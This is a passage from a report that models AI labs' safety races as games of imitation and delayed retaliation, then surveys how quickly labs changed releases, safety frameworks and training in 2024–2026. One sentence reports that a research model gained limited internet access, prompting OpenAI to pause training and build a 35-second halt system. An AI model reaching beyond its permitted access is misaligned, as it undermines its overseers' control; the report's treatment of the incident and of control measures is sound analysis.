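where Π is the payoff to the first strategy when it meets the second. The short race, without ordinary revenue, has payoffs of 1, 0, 2s(1 − p_r) and s(1 − p_r), in that order. The condition becomes

(1 − p_r)s < (Z − 2)/(3Z − 2).

When Z is very large, the right side is one third, which gives the original threshold of 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the risk of disaster must be higher in smaller industries before imitation favors safety.

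| Labs in the population | Required disaster risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | no risk below 1 is enough |

With two labs, an imitator can only compare a safe lab with the unsafe rival that has just beaten it. At a disaster risk of 80%, the unsafe lab expects 0.6 and the safe lab gets nothing, so the imitator copies the unsafe one. A lab that worked out its best response to a safe rival would stay safe, because that earns it 1 rather than 0.6. Imitators in a small industry can therefore adopt a strategy that hurts them because it hurts their rivals more.

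The same applies to more than two labs if they all compete in one race. An unsafe lab then takes the prize from every safe one, so the safe labs earn less in any mixed industry, and imitation never favors safety, whatever the risk. The figure of 0.85 for five labs is based on the more hopeful assumption that they race in pairs, perhaps over different products.

### Will the long run arrive in time?

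How long an industry takes to change depends on how often labs reconsider, how often they try something new, and how likely each attempt is to spread.

Suppose five labs each reconsider their strategy every quarter, and each time a lab has a 1% chance of exploring instead of copying. Together they would explore 5 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.2 times a year on average, or once every five years. A two-year race would have about a 67% chance of ending before any lab explores.

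Most explorations also fail. The next table uses Han and colleagues' fixation formula for a short race, with β = 0.1 and ordinary revenue included. It assumes that an exploring lab always tries the other strategy and that each attempt ends before the next begins.

| Disaster risk | Change | Success with 100 labs | Success with 5 labs | Average wait with 5 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Safe to unsafe | 65% | 90% | 6 years |
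| 70% | Safe to unsafe | 1 in 1,100 | 62% | 8 years |
| 90% | Unsafe to safe | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 6 | 31 years |

Labs in small industries try new strategies less often, but a new strategy has fewer labs to spread to. The difference between small and large industries is greatest at a risk of 70%. At that level, an unsafe lab among a hundred safe ones would earn less than they do, so its strategy would almost never spread. In a group of five, a single unsafe lab lowers its rivals' earnings so much that it earns more than they do, and its strategy usually spreads.

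These waits are still long compared with a two-year race. At 70% risk, a safe industry of five labs has about a 22% chance of an experiment during the race that eventually turns it unsafe. At 90%, an unsafe industry has about a 6% chance of one that eventually turns it safe. In most such races, the labs would finish with the strategies they started with.

The wait is far longer if change requires several labs to experiment at once, as it does in the model of Kandori and colleagues. With the stag hunt payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, five safe labs move to the unsafe equilibrium if two of them switch in the same quarter, which happens about once in 255 years at a 1% exploration rate. Moving back requires four to switch at once, which happens about once in five million years. In the model, the industry is therefore unsafe nearly all the time in the long run, but an industry that started safe would probably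 stay safe for longer than any existing company has been building AI.

Ellison (1993) argues in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that when everyone in a large population can meet everyone else, their behavior over any realistic period depends largely on history. Evolutionary forces are more likely to determine behavior when players interact only with a few neighbors, because a strategy can become established in one small group and spread from there. AI products for separate markets might resemble such neighborhoods, but a handful of companies that all compete for the same prize have no smaller group in which a new strategy could start.

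Labs may explore more than 1% of the time. If each explored in one review out of ten, the five labs would produce two explorations a year, and the 31-year wait at 90% risk would fall to about three years. But explorations would then often overlap, so the assumption that each one ends before the next begins could no longer be relied on. Any forecast from these models therefore needs an estimate of the exploration rate, and experiments with people provide some estimates.

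### Which advice on regulation holds up

The table compares two changes to the model of Han and colleagues: fewer labs and faster revision. Each number is the disaster risk above which revision favors a safe strategy over Always Unsafe. The last column uses the copying rule of Roca and colleagues with expected payoffs.

| Strategy and race | Many races per revision, 100 labs | Many races per revision, 5 labs | One race per revision |
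|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, short race | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| Always Safe, long race | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Conditionally Safe, long race | 0.25 | 0.19 | almost 0 |

The case for regulating the dilemma zone of a short race holds under both changes. An industry where every lab is safe earns more than one where every lab is unsafe when the risk is above 33%. This doesn't depend on when labs revise their strategies, because all labs in each industry already do the same thing. The dilemma zone, where imitation leads labs away from the better outcome, widens from risks of 33–78% to 33–85% with five labs, and covers nearly all risks above 33% if labs copy after each race.

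The advice to leave the compliance zone alone no longer holds. At a risk of 80%, an industry of a hundred labs would tend toward safety without help, but an industry of five would not. Even at 90%, where five labs do tend toward safety, an industry that began unsafe would need decades to get there. Han and colleagues acknowledge that encouraging labs in this zone to adopt safe conduct sooner could be useful. For a small industry in a short race, that encouragement may matter more than where the labs would eventually end up.

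In the long race, Always Safe needs only slightly more risk than before. The bottom row is less reliable because it omits the disaster risk that Conditionally Safe labs run when they match an unsafe rival. Including that risk would make the slow-revision threshold 0.50 for five labs as well as for 100, and neither strategy would have an advantage with one race per revision.

Waiting times also affect how long a rule has to stay in force. Suppose a regulator makes all five labs in a short race develop safely and then lifts the rule, and the labs go on exploring once every five years. At a disaster risk of 90%, an unsafe newcomer would succeed about once in 105 attempts, so safety would last more than 500 years on average. At 70%, it would last about eight years, even though no lab that calculated its own best response would want to be the first to abandon safety. A temporary rule could therefore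 be enough when the risk is 90%, but at 70% the regulator would have to keep enforcing it.

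## How delay in detecting and answering a rival changes the outcome

A lab that plans to cut corners whenever a rival does will deter that rival only if it responds soon enough. Modelers can find out how soon by varying only the reaction lag and keeping the strategy and payoffs fixed.

### The longest lag a threat can survive

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are yearly earnings: R while both labs play safe, P while both play unsafe, and T for playing unsafe against a safe rival. Each lab threatens to switch to unsafe play permanently if the other plays unsafe, but takes τ years to notice and respond. Both discount future earnings at rate r. The race ends at a constant rate h, whatever the labs do, so it lasts 1/h years on average, and neither lab earns anything afterward.

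Because of discounting and the chance that the race will be over, a dollar due in t years is worth e^(−(r+h)t) dollars today. Playing safe forever is then worth R/(r + h) to each lab. A lab that cheats earns T until its rival responds and P from then on, which is worth

[T − (T − P) × e^(−(r+h)τ)]/(r + h).

The threat works if cheating is worth no more than playing safe. Solving for τ gives

τ ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]/(r + h).

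The sucker's payoff S does not appear, because the cheater doesn't bear its victim's loss.

The next table uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year. The last column is for a random lag that has the same chance of ending at every moment. In that case the average lag can be as long as (R − P)/[(T − R)(r + h)].

| Rate at which the race ends (h) | Average race | Longest fixed lag | Longest average random lag |
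|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never ends | 6.9 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 a year | 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 a year | 6 months | 4 months | just under 6 months |

In the middle row, playing safe is worth 5. Cheating is worth less than that (4.7) if the rival takes one year to respond, but more (6.3) if it takes two. A random lag weakens cooperation less than a fixed lag with the same average, because a cheater can't rule out a quick response.

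The payoffs in the report's first table (4, 3 and 2) give the same limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, which didn't change a lab's best response in a single round. In the repeated game, the same cut raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.8 years in a race that lasts two years on average, because retaliation leaves the cheater with a lower payoff.

A prize at the finish has the opposite effect. Suppose the labs split a prize of 10 when the race ends, unless one of them is cheating at that moment and takes it all. The limit falls from 1.2 years to about seven months in the two-year race, and from four months to about four weeks in the six-month race. A cheater in the shorter race has a good chance of winning before anyone can respond.

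A known deadline also leaves less room for delay. Friedman and Oprea analyzed games of fixed length whose players, like Radner's, ignore small losses. With payoffs of 18 for temptation, 10 for cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, they predict that the median pair will cooperate for a share of the game equal to

1 − √2 × 18/(10 − 4) × τ,

where τ is the lag as a fraction of the game's length. This reaches zero when the lag is 24% of the game. With the same payoffs and a random ending, the earlier formula allows a lag of up to 56% of the average length if the labs don't discount. In their experiment, people failed to establish cooperation when the lag was a quarter or half of the game.

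Cooperation can survive long lags if players are patient enough, because the limit on the lag grows without bound as r + h approaches zero. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) proved a much more general result of this kind for games where information about past play arrives after random delays. Their players deliberately wait before responding to what they learn. Labs in an AI race that might end within two years have little reason to be so patient, even if they discount the future very little.

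The formula also assumes that labs retaliate forever. When players forgive, a longer delay doesn't always reduce cooperation. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had pairs of AI agents play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma with the table's values of T, R and P. Mutual cooperation fell when the delay rose from zero to five or ten seconds, but partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. The agents tended to retaliate briefly and then forgive, and a long delay made these cycles of exploitation and retaliation less frequent. Nishimoto and colleagues gave the agents very agreeable personalities, so competing companies may behave differently.

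### When progress stays hidden until deployment

A higher h shortens the longest workable lag because a race that may end soon leaves less time for punishment. Danger can lengthen that lag if the labs' own conduct causes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can race or pace along a safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Only deployment reveals a firm's progress, earns it money and exposes both firms to danger.

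Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing for L units of time, then sees the deployed model and races forever. By then the cheater has a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress. It keeps this lead permanently because both firms now move at full speed.

The value of cheating can be worked out from their formulas. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold and the numbers used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), it is

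B(L) = (1 − E)/(1.5 + λ) + E/(2 + λ), where E = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

The first term covers the time before the rival responds, and the second covers the race that follows. Permanent pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal at the maximum lag

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

| Hazard | Maximum lag L* | If a unit is ten years | Lasting gain in profit from the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months | 4% |
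| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.7 years | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years | 36% |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | not applicable |

The last column compares the cheater's profit with what it would earn in a level race. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm would forgo a lead that raises its profit by 36% throughout the race, because taking the lead would expose it to the danger. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm wouldn't gain by cheating even if its rival never reacted, so each firm can pace without watching the other. Below 0.5, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.

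The limit in years depends heavily on the discount rate. At a hazard of 0.75, halving the discount rate from 30% to 15% a year raises the limit from 2.7 to 6.3 years.

A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. When two firms start level, both racing is a Nash equilibrium, however long the lag and however great the hazard. A firm that slowed down alone would lose profit without reducing the danger, because its rival would still be pushing the frontier forward.

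In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, delay does less harm when unsafe development can cause a disaster that ends both labs' earnings. In the race that lasts two years on average, the longest workable lag rises from 1.2 to 1.7 years if the disaster strikes at a rate of 0.2 a year while at least one lab is unsafe. At 0.4 a year, the limit disappears. This disaster discourages cheating because it threatens the labs only if someone cheats, whereas a chance that the race will simply end lowers the value of both restraint and cheating.

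### When news of a stop travels slowly

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops racing can't restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. News of a stop reaches the other firm after a random delay averaging 1/ω. Until then, the other firm can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still racing.

In their main example, the hazard λ is constant and greater than α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. Each firm would therefore stop immediately if it knew that the other had stopped. The next table gives the value of three outcomes, per unit of current profit, when r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

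| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both race until disaster | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never learns of it | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 to the firm that stops |
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |

A firm that stops first gets 0.74 plus a fraction of the difference between 10 and 0.74. That fraction is ω/(ω + r + λ + β), which grows as news travels faster. Stopping first is worth as much as racing forever when

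ω = rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 in the example. If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although they could also stop together. If it is shorter, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

A delay of 15 units is very long, since a continuing race ends in disaster after one unit on average. At that threshold, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before disaster. A firm would still take that chance, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

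The threshold falls as the hazard rises, so firms can cooperate with slower news when the technology is more dangerous. It rises with α, because a firm gives up more growth by stopping, and with r, because impatient firms care less about the safe profits that follow a joint stop.

Even when news is fast enough to end the race, firms may continue past the point where they would have stopped under perfect observation, because each would rather stop second and gain a small lead. The shorter the delay, the smaller that lead. In the example, when news is fast, outlasting the rival raises a firm's payoff by about 7.5/ω, while each unit of time that both keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by 7.5. Neither firm therefore has a reason to hold out much longer than the news takes to arrive.

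Fudenberg and Koh turn this reasoning into a limit on the average overshoot. Let K be the highest possible sum of the hazard and the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit, and let κ be the lowest value of that second rate when the firms are level. If ω is greater than ω₀ = eK(r + K)/κ, the average overshoot in any equilibrium is at most

1/ω + eK/[κ(ω − ω₀)].

In the example, K is 1.25, κ is 0.25 and ω₀ is about 18. An average delay of 0.01 units keeps the overshoot below 0.18 units, and a delay of 0.001 keeps it below 0.015. When ω is between 1/15 and 18, the firms eventually stop, but this formula gives no upper limit on how late.

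### How faster news can weaken restraint

These results assume that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may instead be a type that never stops. They use "trust" to mean the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can stop together on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival learns of the stop sooner and follows sooner. But it undermines a joint stop. A firm that is supposed to stop today can keep going until it hears that its rival has stopped, in case the rival never does. Faster news makes this waiting more attractive, because the firm spends less extra time racing if its rival did stop on schedule. If both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

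With the same numbers as before and an 8% chance that the rival is rational, getting news faster has one effect when the delay is long and the opposite effect when it is short.

| Average delay of the news | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Firms always race forever |
| Less than 0.56 units | One firm may stop first, and a rational rival follows |

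Shortening the delay from three units to one would remove the only equilibrium in which firms show restraint. Shortening it further, to half a unit, would bring restraint back in a different form, with one firm leading. Even if firms learned of a rival's move instantly, two rational firms at this level of trust could still race forever with a probability of up to 30%.

The reversal happens only when the firms are unusually suspicious of each other. With these numbers, their formulas imply that each firm must put the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. If that chance is below about 5%, the firms race no matter how fast news travels. If a firm put it at 50%, faster news would not be a danger. Other payoffs would shift this range, but the example is a weak argument against transparency between labs that think their competitors are probably reasonable.

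### Learning sooner and acting sooner

In the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a month of detection lag does as much harm as a month of response lag, but the two need different remedies. Outside audits, whistleblower protections and mandatory reports can help a lab learn sooner that its rival has sped up, but they can't make the lab's board decide faster or release the lab from a contract.

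Fudenberg and Koh focus on detection. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems, work inside the company. Because the response lag in their model is zero, faster detection alone would shorten the whole reaction lag.

A real lab would still need time to act. In the example near the start of this report, lab A needed four months to discover that B had cut its safety testing and another five to respond. This nine-month delay is within the limit of 1.2 years for a race that lasts two years on average, but it exceeds the limit of four months for a race that averages six months. In the shorter race, B would gain by cheating even if transparency eliminated the detection lag, because A's five-month response alone exceeds the limit.

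Adding a response lag to the example from *Racing to Ruin* gives a similar result. Suppose that after a firm learns its rival has stopped, it needs a fixed time to stop too and keeps advancing until then.

| Response lag | Slowest average news that makes stopping first worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 units |
| 1 unit | 3.3 units |
| 2 units | 0.3 units |
| 2.3 units or more | none, even if news is instant |

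A fixed response lag of two time units does far more harm than a news delay that averages two units, because the news sometimes arrives almost immediately. A firm that always needs two units to stop exposes both firms to the danger for at least that long. If slow decisions or long contracts set a minimum response time, someone who knows only the average lag could think cooperation is easier than it is.

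A lab could respond faster by deciding in advance what it would do if a rival sped up, and by signing contracts that allow it to change its schedule. These preparations can deter a rival only if it knows about them and expects a quick response. Both labs must be able to respond quickly for cooperation to hold. Suppose a lab gains by cheating only if its rival takes more than fourteen months to respond, and A can respond within three months while B needs eighteen. B then has no reason to cheat, but A does, and making A faster wouldn't change that.

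A lab that has paused wants its rival to find out quickly, so it may voluntarily disclose what it is doing, while a lab that has secretly sped up wants to delay detection. Voluntary disclosure is therefore better suited to confirming a pause than to catching a lab that has broken one.

Faster reports may even do harm if they are unreliable. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's warning about noisy evidence concerned how often firms can act. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) also examines the lag before partners receive accumulated information. Shortening this lag has the same effect as lowering the interest rate if partners observe each other perfectly, but it makes cooperation harder if they see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct and the interest rate is already low. A regulator that replaced a careful annual audit with noisy monthly indicators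 could therefore make restraint harder to sustain, even though labs would learn of changes sooner.

### Models that differ in more than timing

Comparing published race models would not isolate the effect of delay. Some let labs respond immediately and others only after a full round, but the models also differ in who is harmed by a disaster.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game from Fernández Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, so a company that copies its rival's last move reacts with a lag of about a ninth of an average race. A company's unsafe choices raise its own risk of a disaster, which wipes out all of its earnings but none of its rival's, while a disaster in either of Fudenberg and Koh's models ends both companies' profits. If companies cut corners more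 often in the round-based game than in those models, the reason could be the one-round lag, the fact that a disaster hurts only one company, or both.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 still hold, the sucker's payoff S is 0.9, and the race lasts two years on average. Unsafe conduct now brings a disaster at a rate of 0.2 a year. Suppose B cheats and A must decide whether to carry out its threat.

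| Who loses in a disaster | A stays safe | A retaliates | Longest lag that sustains safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs, if either is unsafe | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.7 years |
| Only the lab that was unsafe | 1.50 | 1.25 | none |

If a disaster would hit both labs, B has already put A in danger, so A retaliates because doing so adds no risk. If a disaster would hit only the unsafe lab, A is protected as long as it stays safe and would lose that protection by retaliating. B can work this out, so it cheats however quickly A can respond. The ordinary payoffs, the level of risk and the labs' speed are the same in both rows.

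The difference disappears if S is 0, because A then prefers to retaliate in both cases. The effect of who bears the disaster therefore depends on the other payoffs too, so no simple correction would make results from different models comparable. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers have to change the lag within a single model, as Fudenberg and Koh do with L, or within a single experiment, as Friedman and Oprea did by dividing the same 60 seconds into more and more rounds.

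## How fast AI companies and governments have changed course

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI presented a range of new products at its developer conference and signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It had stopped training its most capable models nine days earlier and didn't resume until October 1. OpenAI was therefore selling faster, researching more slowly and promising better audits at the same time. How quickly a lab changes course depends on what it is changing, so estimates of that speed need separate evidence for each kind of decision.

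### New models arrive within weeks of each other

Labs release models faster than they do almost anything else. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch AI models by changing a line of code. They call a version "frontier" if, on arrival, its capability is in the top tenth of the models on sale. Between February 2024 and May 2026, 30 frontier versions appeared. Eight came from Anthropic, which earned more on the marketplace than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's frontier release.

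Zhang and colleagues believe that some of these releases were responses to rivals, but their method can't distinguish those from releases that would have happened anyway.

Labs have good reason to hurry. On the OpenRouter marketplace, a frontier version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96% in its first year, and newer versions from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses. A new frontier version typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of launch. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and large companies with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere, so a lab that depends on those contracts may feel less pressure.

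Zhang and colleagues also model two developers who choose each month whether to pay a fixed cost to release their latest technology or keep their current version. If a release costs between 0.4% and 0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival. If it costs 4% to 6%, the gap between the rivals' releases grows to five or six months. At costs between 1% and 3%, the developers never settle into a stable pattern, because each one's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's.

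The one-week gap in the data is shorter than any gap this model can produce. Developers in the model decide once a month and never release in the same month, so the shortest possible gap is a month. Even a model fitted to this market therefore has labs acting more slowly than they seem to in practice.

### The week after Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used index of model capability. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 eight days later. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Opus 5 went to the top of the index, and counts both it and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash among the competitive responses to K3.

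Training a frontier model takes longer than eight days, so Anthropic must have had most of Opus 5 ready before K3 came out. At most, K3 could have affected the launch date, the price or the final adjustments. Some commentators have suggested that American labs keep finished models in reserve to release when a competitor catches up. Taboga considers the sequence of events consistent with this but notes that no public evidence confirms it.

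The launch also fits an ordinary schedule. Opus 5 was Anthropic's fourth model in two months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*). Dianne Penn, a product leader at Anthropic, told Reuters that it reflected a rapid pace of development (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Opus 5 AI model*). K3 also hadn't taken the lead from Anthropic, whose Fable 5 still ranked above it.

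A lab can also have unreleased technology without holding it back to use against rivals. In the release model of Zhang and colleagues, every launch has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and setting up servers, so a lab saves up improvements until they justify that cost. Between launches, it always has something better than its customers can buy. A rival's release might lead it to launch a little early, which to outsiders would look much like releasing technology it had deliberately held in reserve.

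Moonshot had to change course first, and for a different reason. Within four days of the release, it had stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity to serve the model.

### Slower answers to a rival

AI companies can change a price in minutes but rarely do, competing instead by offering a better model for the same money. Developers who keep their model weights private changed a version's list price in only 4.8% of months, or about once every 21 months. Around the turn of 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models at about a tenth of the usual price. Zhang and colleagues examined the eight weeks from January 20 and found that existing list prices barely moved.

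Anthropic's July launch followed this pattern. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). Opus 5 cost $5, the same as the model it replaced, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) promoted its better performance at that price.

A lab that answers a rival's launch within a week may still need most of a year to match what the rival can do. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 occasions when a developer's own release moved it sharply ahead, and compared its best model with the average of the five leading developers. The developer kept about 65% of its initial lead after six months and about 39% after a year. They estimated that half of a lead disappears in about eleven months, with a plausible range from six months to four years.

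Changing a business model took longer than changing a product. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download its weights. OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on March 31 that it would do so again, and OpenAI released the models on August 5. It therefore took ten weeks to commit publicly and another eighteen to deliver. Taboga describes the move as partly a response to DeepSeek. This is one of the few cases where the decision and its execution can be dated separately.

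Labs are slower still to withdraw old models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral typically stop serving a version 16 months after its release. They usually announce the withdrawal about 11 months after release, when the version has only 2.5% of its peak share left. This gives customers the time they need to move their software.

### Training runs and data centers

The slower parts of AI development take months or years. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 says pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, took less than two months. A lab can interrupt a run at any time, but answering a rival with a new base model takes the full pre-training period, plus time to prepare the data beforehand and to refine and test the model afterwards.

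Data centers take longer, and the time varies widely. xAI says it built the first phase of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days in 2024 and doubled its size in another 92. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, construction began in June 2024, and Oracle started delivering the first Nvidia server racks for OpenAI a year later. These figures leave out the time to find a site, arrange power and raise money.

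The equipment then ties up capital for years. Large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over five to six years. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that the four biggest American cloud providers would spend about $325 billion on capital projects in 2025. A lab that wants to speed up next month must rely mainly on chips ordered long before. It can move chips from serving customers to research much sooner than it can get new ones, but it gives up revenue by doing so.

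This matters for models in which labs deter each other by threatening to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can go from pacing to full speed instantly. A real lab could carry out such a threat quickly only if it had spare computing power or was willing to take some away from its customers.

### Rewriting a safety framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. These policies are the closest thing the companies have to written strategies. The table covers the major versions up to February 2026.

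| Company | Policy | First version | Later major versions | Months between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | October 2024, February 2026 | 13, 16 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 | 9, 8 |

The interval between versions doesn't show how quickly a company can react, because the company might have debated a revision for a year or written it in a week after leaving the old text alone for a year. Anthropic took 16 months between major revisions, but it also made smaller changes in between, including one that its product schedule made urgent. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the range of insiders that its next level of security had to protect against. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and applied that level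 for the first time.

All three companies have policies that let them take rivals' safeguards into account. Anthropic's 2024 version allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, the company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

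A company that used one of these clauses would be changing its action under an existing strategy. The strategy resembles that of the conditionally safe labs in Han and colleagues' race, but those labs automatically copy a rival's last move. These clauses only permit a company to respond, so a competitor can't be sure what would happen. OpenAI's conditions would also slow its response, although the public acknowledgment would let rivals learn of the response immediately.

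Anthropic's February 2026 version, by contrast, was a strategy revision. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. The original commitment lasted about 29 months. Models with permanent strategies would not capture this change. Neither would models in which labs revise only by copying a more successful rival, because Anthropic explained the change by pointing to what the race had become.

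### Two pauses

After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. It now trains these models without live internet access and has built a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In a future emergency, nearly all the delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

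Earlier, on August 18, OpenAI announced a narrower pause. For two weeks, it would stop some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Axios reported the pause in an article about OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules.

Together the pauses lasted less than a month. In Gan's model, an industry would have to stop for about 43 months at the start of the takeoff period to reduce the risk as much as his common rule does. OpenAI's much narrower purpose in September was to regain control of its own training systems. The episode shows that a leading lab can stop its most important work on short notice and start again, which the firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't do. It offers little evidence about whether a lab would stop to encourage its rivals to do the same, or how long it would wait for them.

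OpenAI also continued its other work during the pause. On the tenth day, it held its developer conference and presented new products designed to act more independently, so a rival watching only its launches would have seen no restraint.

### Calls to slow down

Lab leaders had meanwhile become more willing to talk about slowing the whole industry. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said on stage that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined. By September, Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown, and Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slower frontier development. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed his call, but this report is weak evidence for the endorsements.

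Financial decisions from the same weeks are mixed evidence of a change in course. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

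Statements like these are easy to make and leave a lab free to act as before. Rivals can still learn something from them about the lab's preferences, which matters in a stag hunt. But a lab that wanted its competitors to slow down would also have reason to call for a slowdown, even if it didn't plan to slow down itself.

### What the White House Accord binds

The companies took their most visible joint step on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu describes it as Washington's response to a run of serious AI safety failures.

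The signatories agreed to four voluntary steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). These include setting up "robust internal controls", hiring an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and creating a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

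None of the reported steps limits how fast a company may train or release models, and the reports mention no penalty for breaking the agreement. Amodei called the agreement "a start" and said the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, each company would have to know what the others were doing. In the model of voluntary commitments by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, a lab notices every broken promise and can slow the offender down. Under the Accord, however, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the audited company's own board. The board might learn sooner that the company's controls had failed, but competitors would find out only if somebody published the result.

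The Accord could still save time in two ways. An auditor who is already inside a company could later report to a regulator or to other labs without needing months to get started. And a board committee that reviews safety regularly might decide faster in an emergency than a board that had never discussed the subject.

### What outsiders learn, and when

A lab's rivals can see a release the same day but may need longer to understand it. DeepSeek released R1 on a Monday, and stock prices moved mainly between Friday and the following Monday, after independent analyses and adoption figures had circulated. By contrast, investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately. Taboga warns that other news affected prices in both periods, so the size of the movements can't be attributed to the releases alone.

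Progress inside a lab can stay hidden for much longer. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card for the model, and the public first saw it in March 2023. For those seven months, anyone who judged OpenAI by its products was looking at older technology. In the earlier example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasts two years on average, the longest workable lag is 1.2 years, and seven months is just under half of that. In a race that averages six months, the limit is four months, so the delay in seeing a rival's progress exceeds it before anyone has begun to respond.

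Labs sometimes shorten this delay voluntarily. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it wouldn't release a model with that level of ability for several months. Competitors learned about the capability well before they could test it. But labs choose which results to announce, and they have more reason to reveal an achievement than a shortcut.

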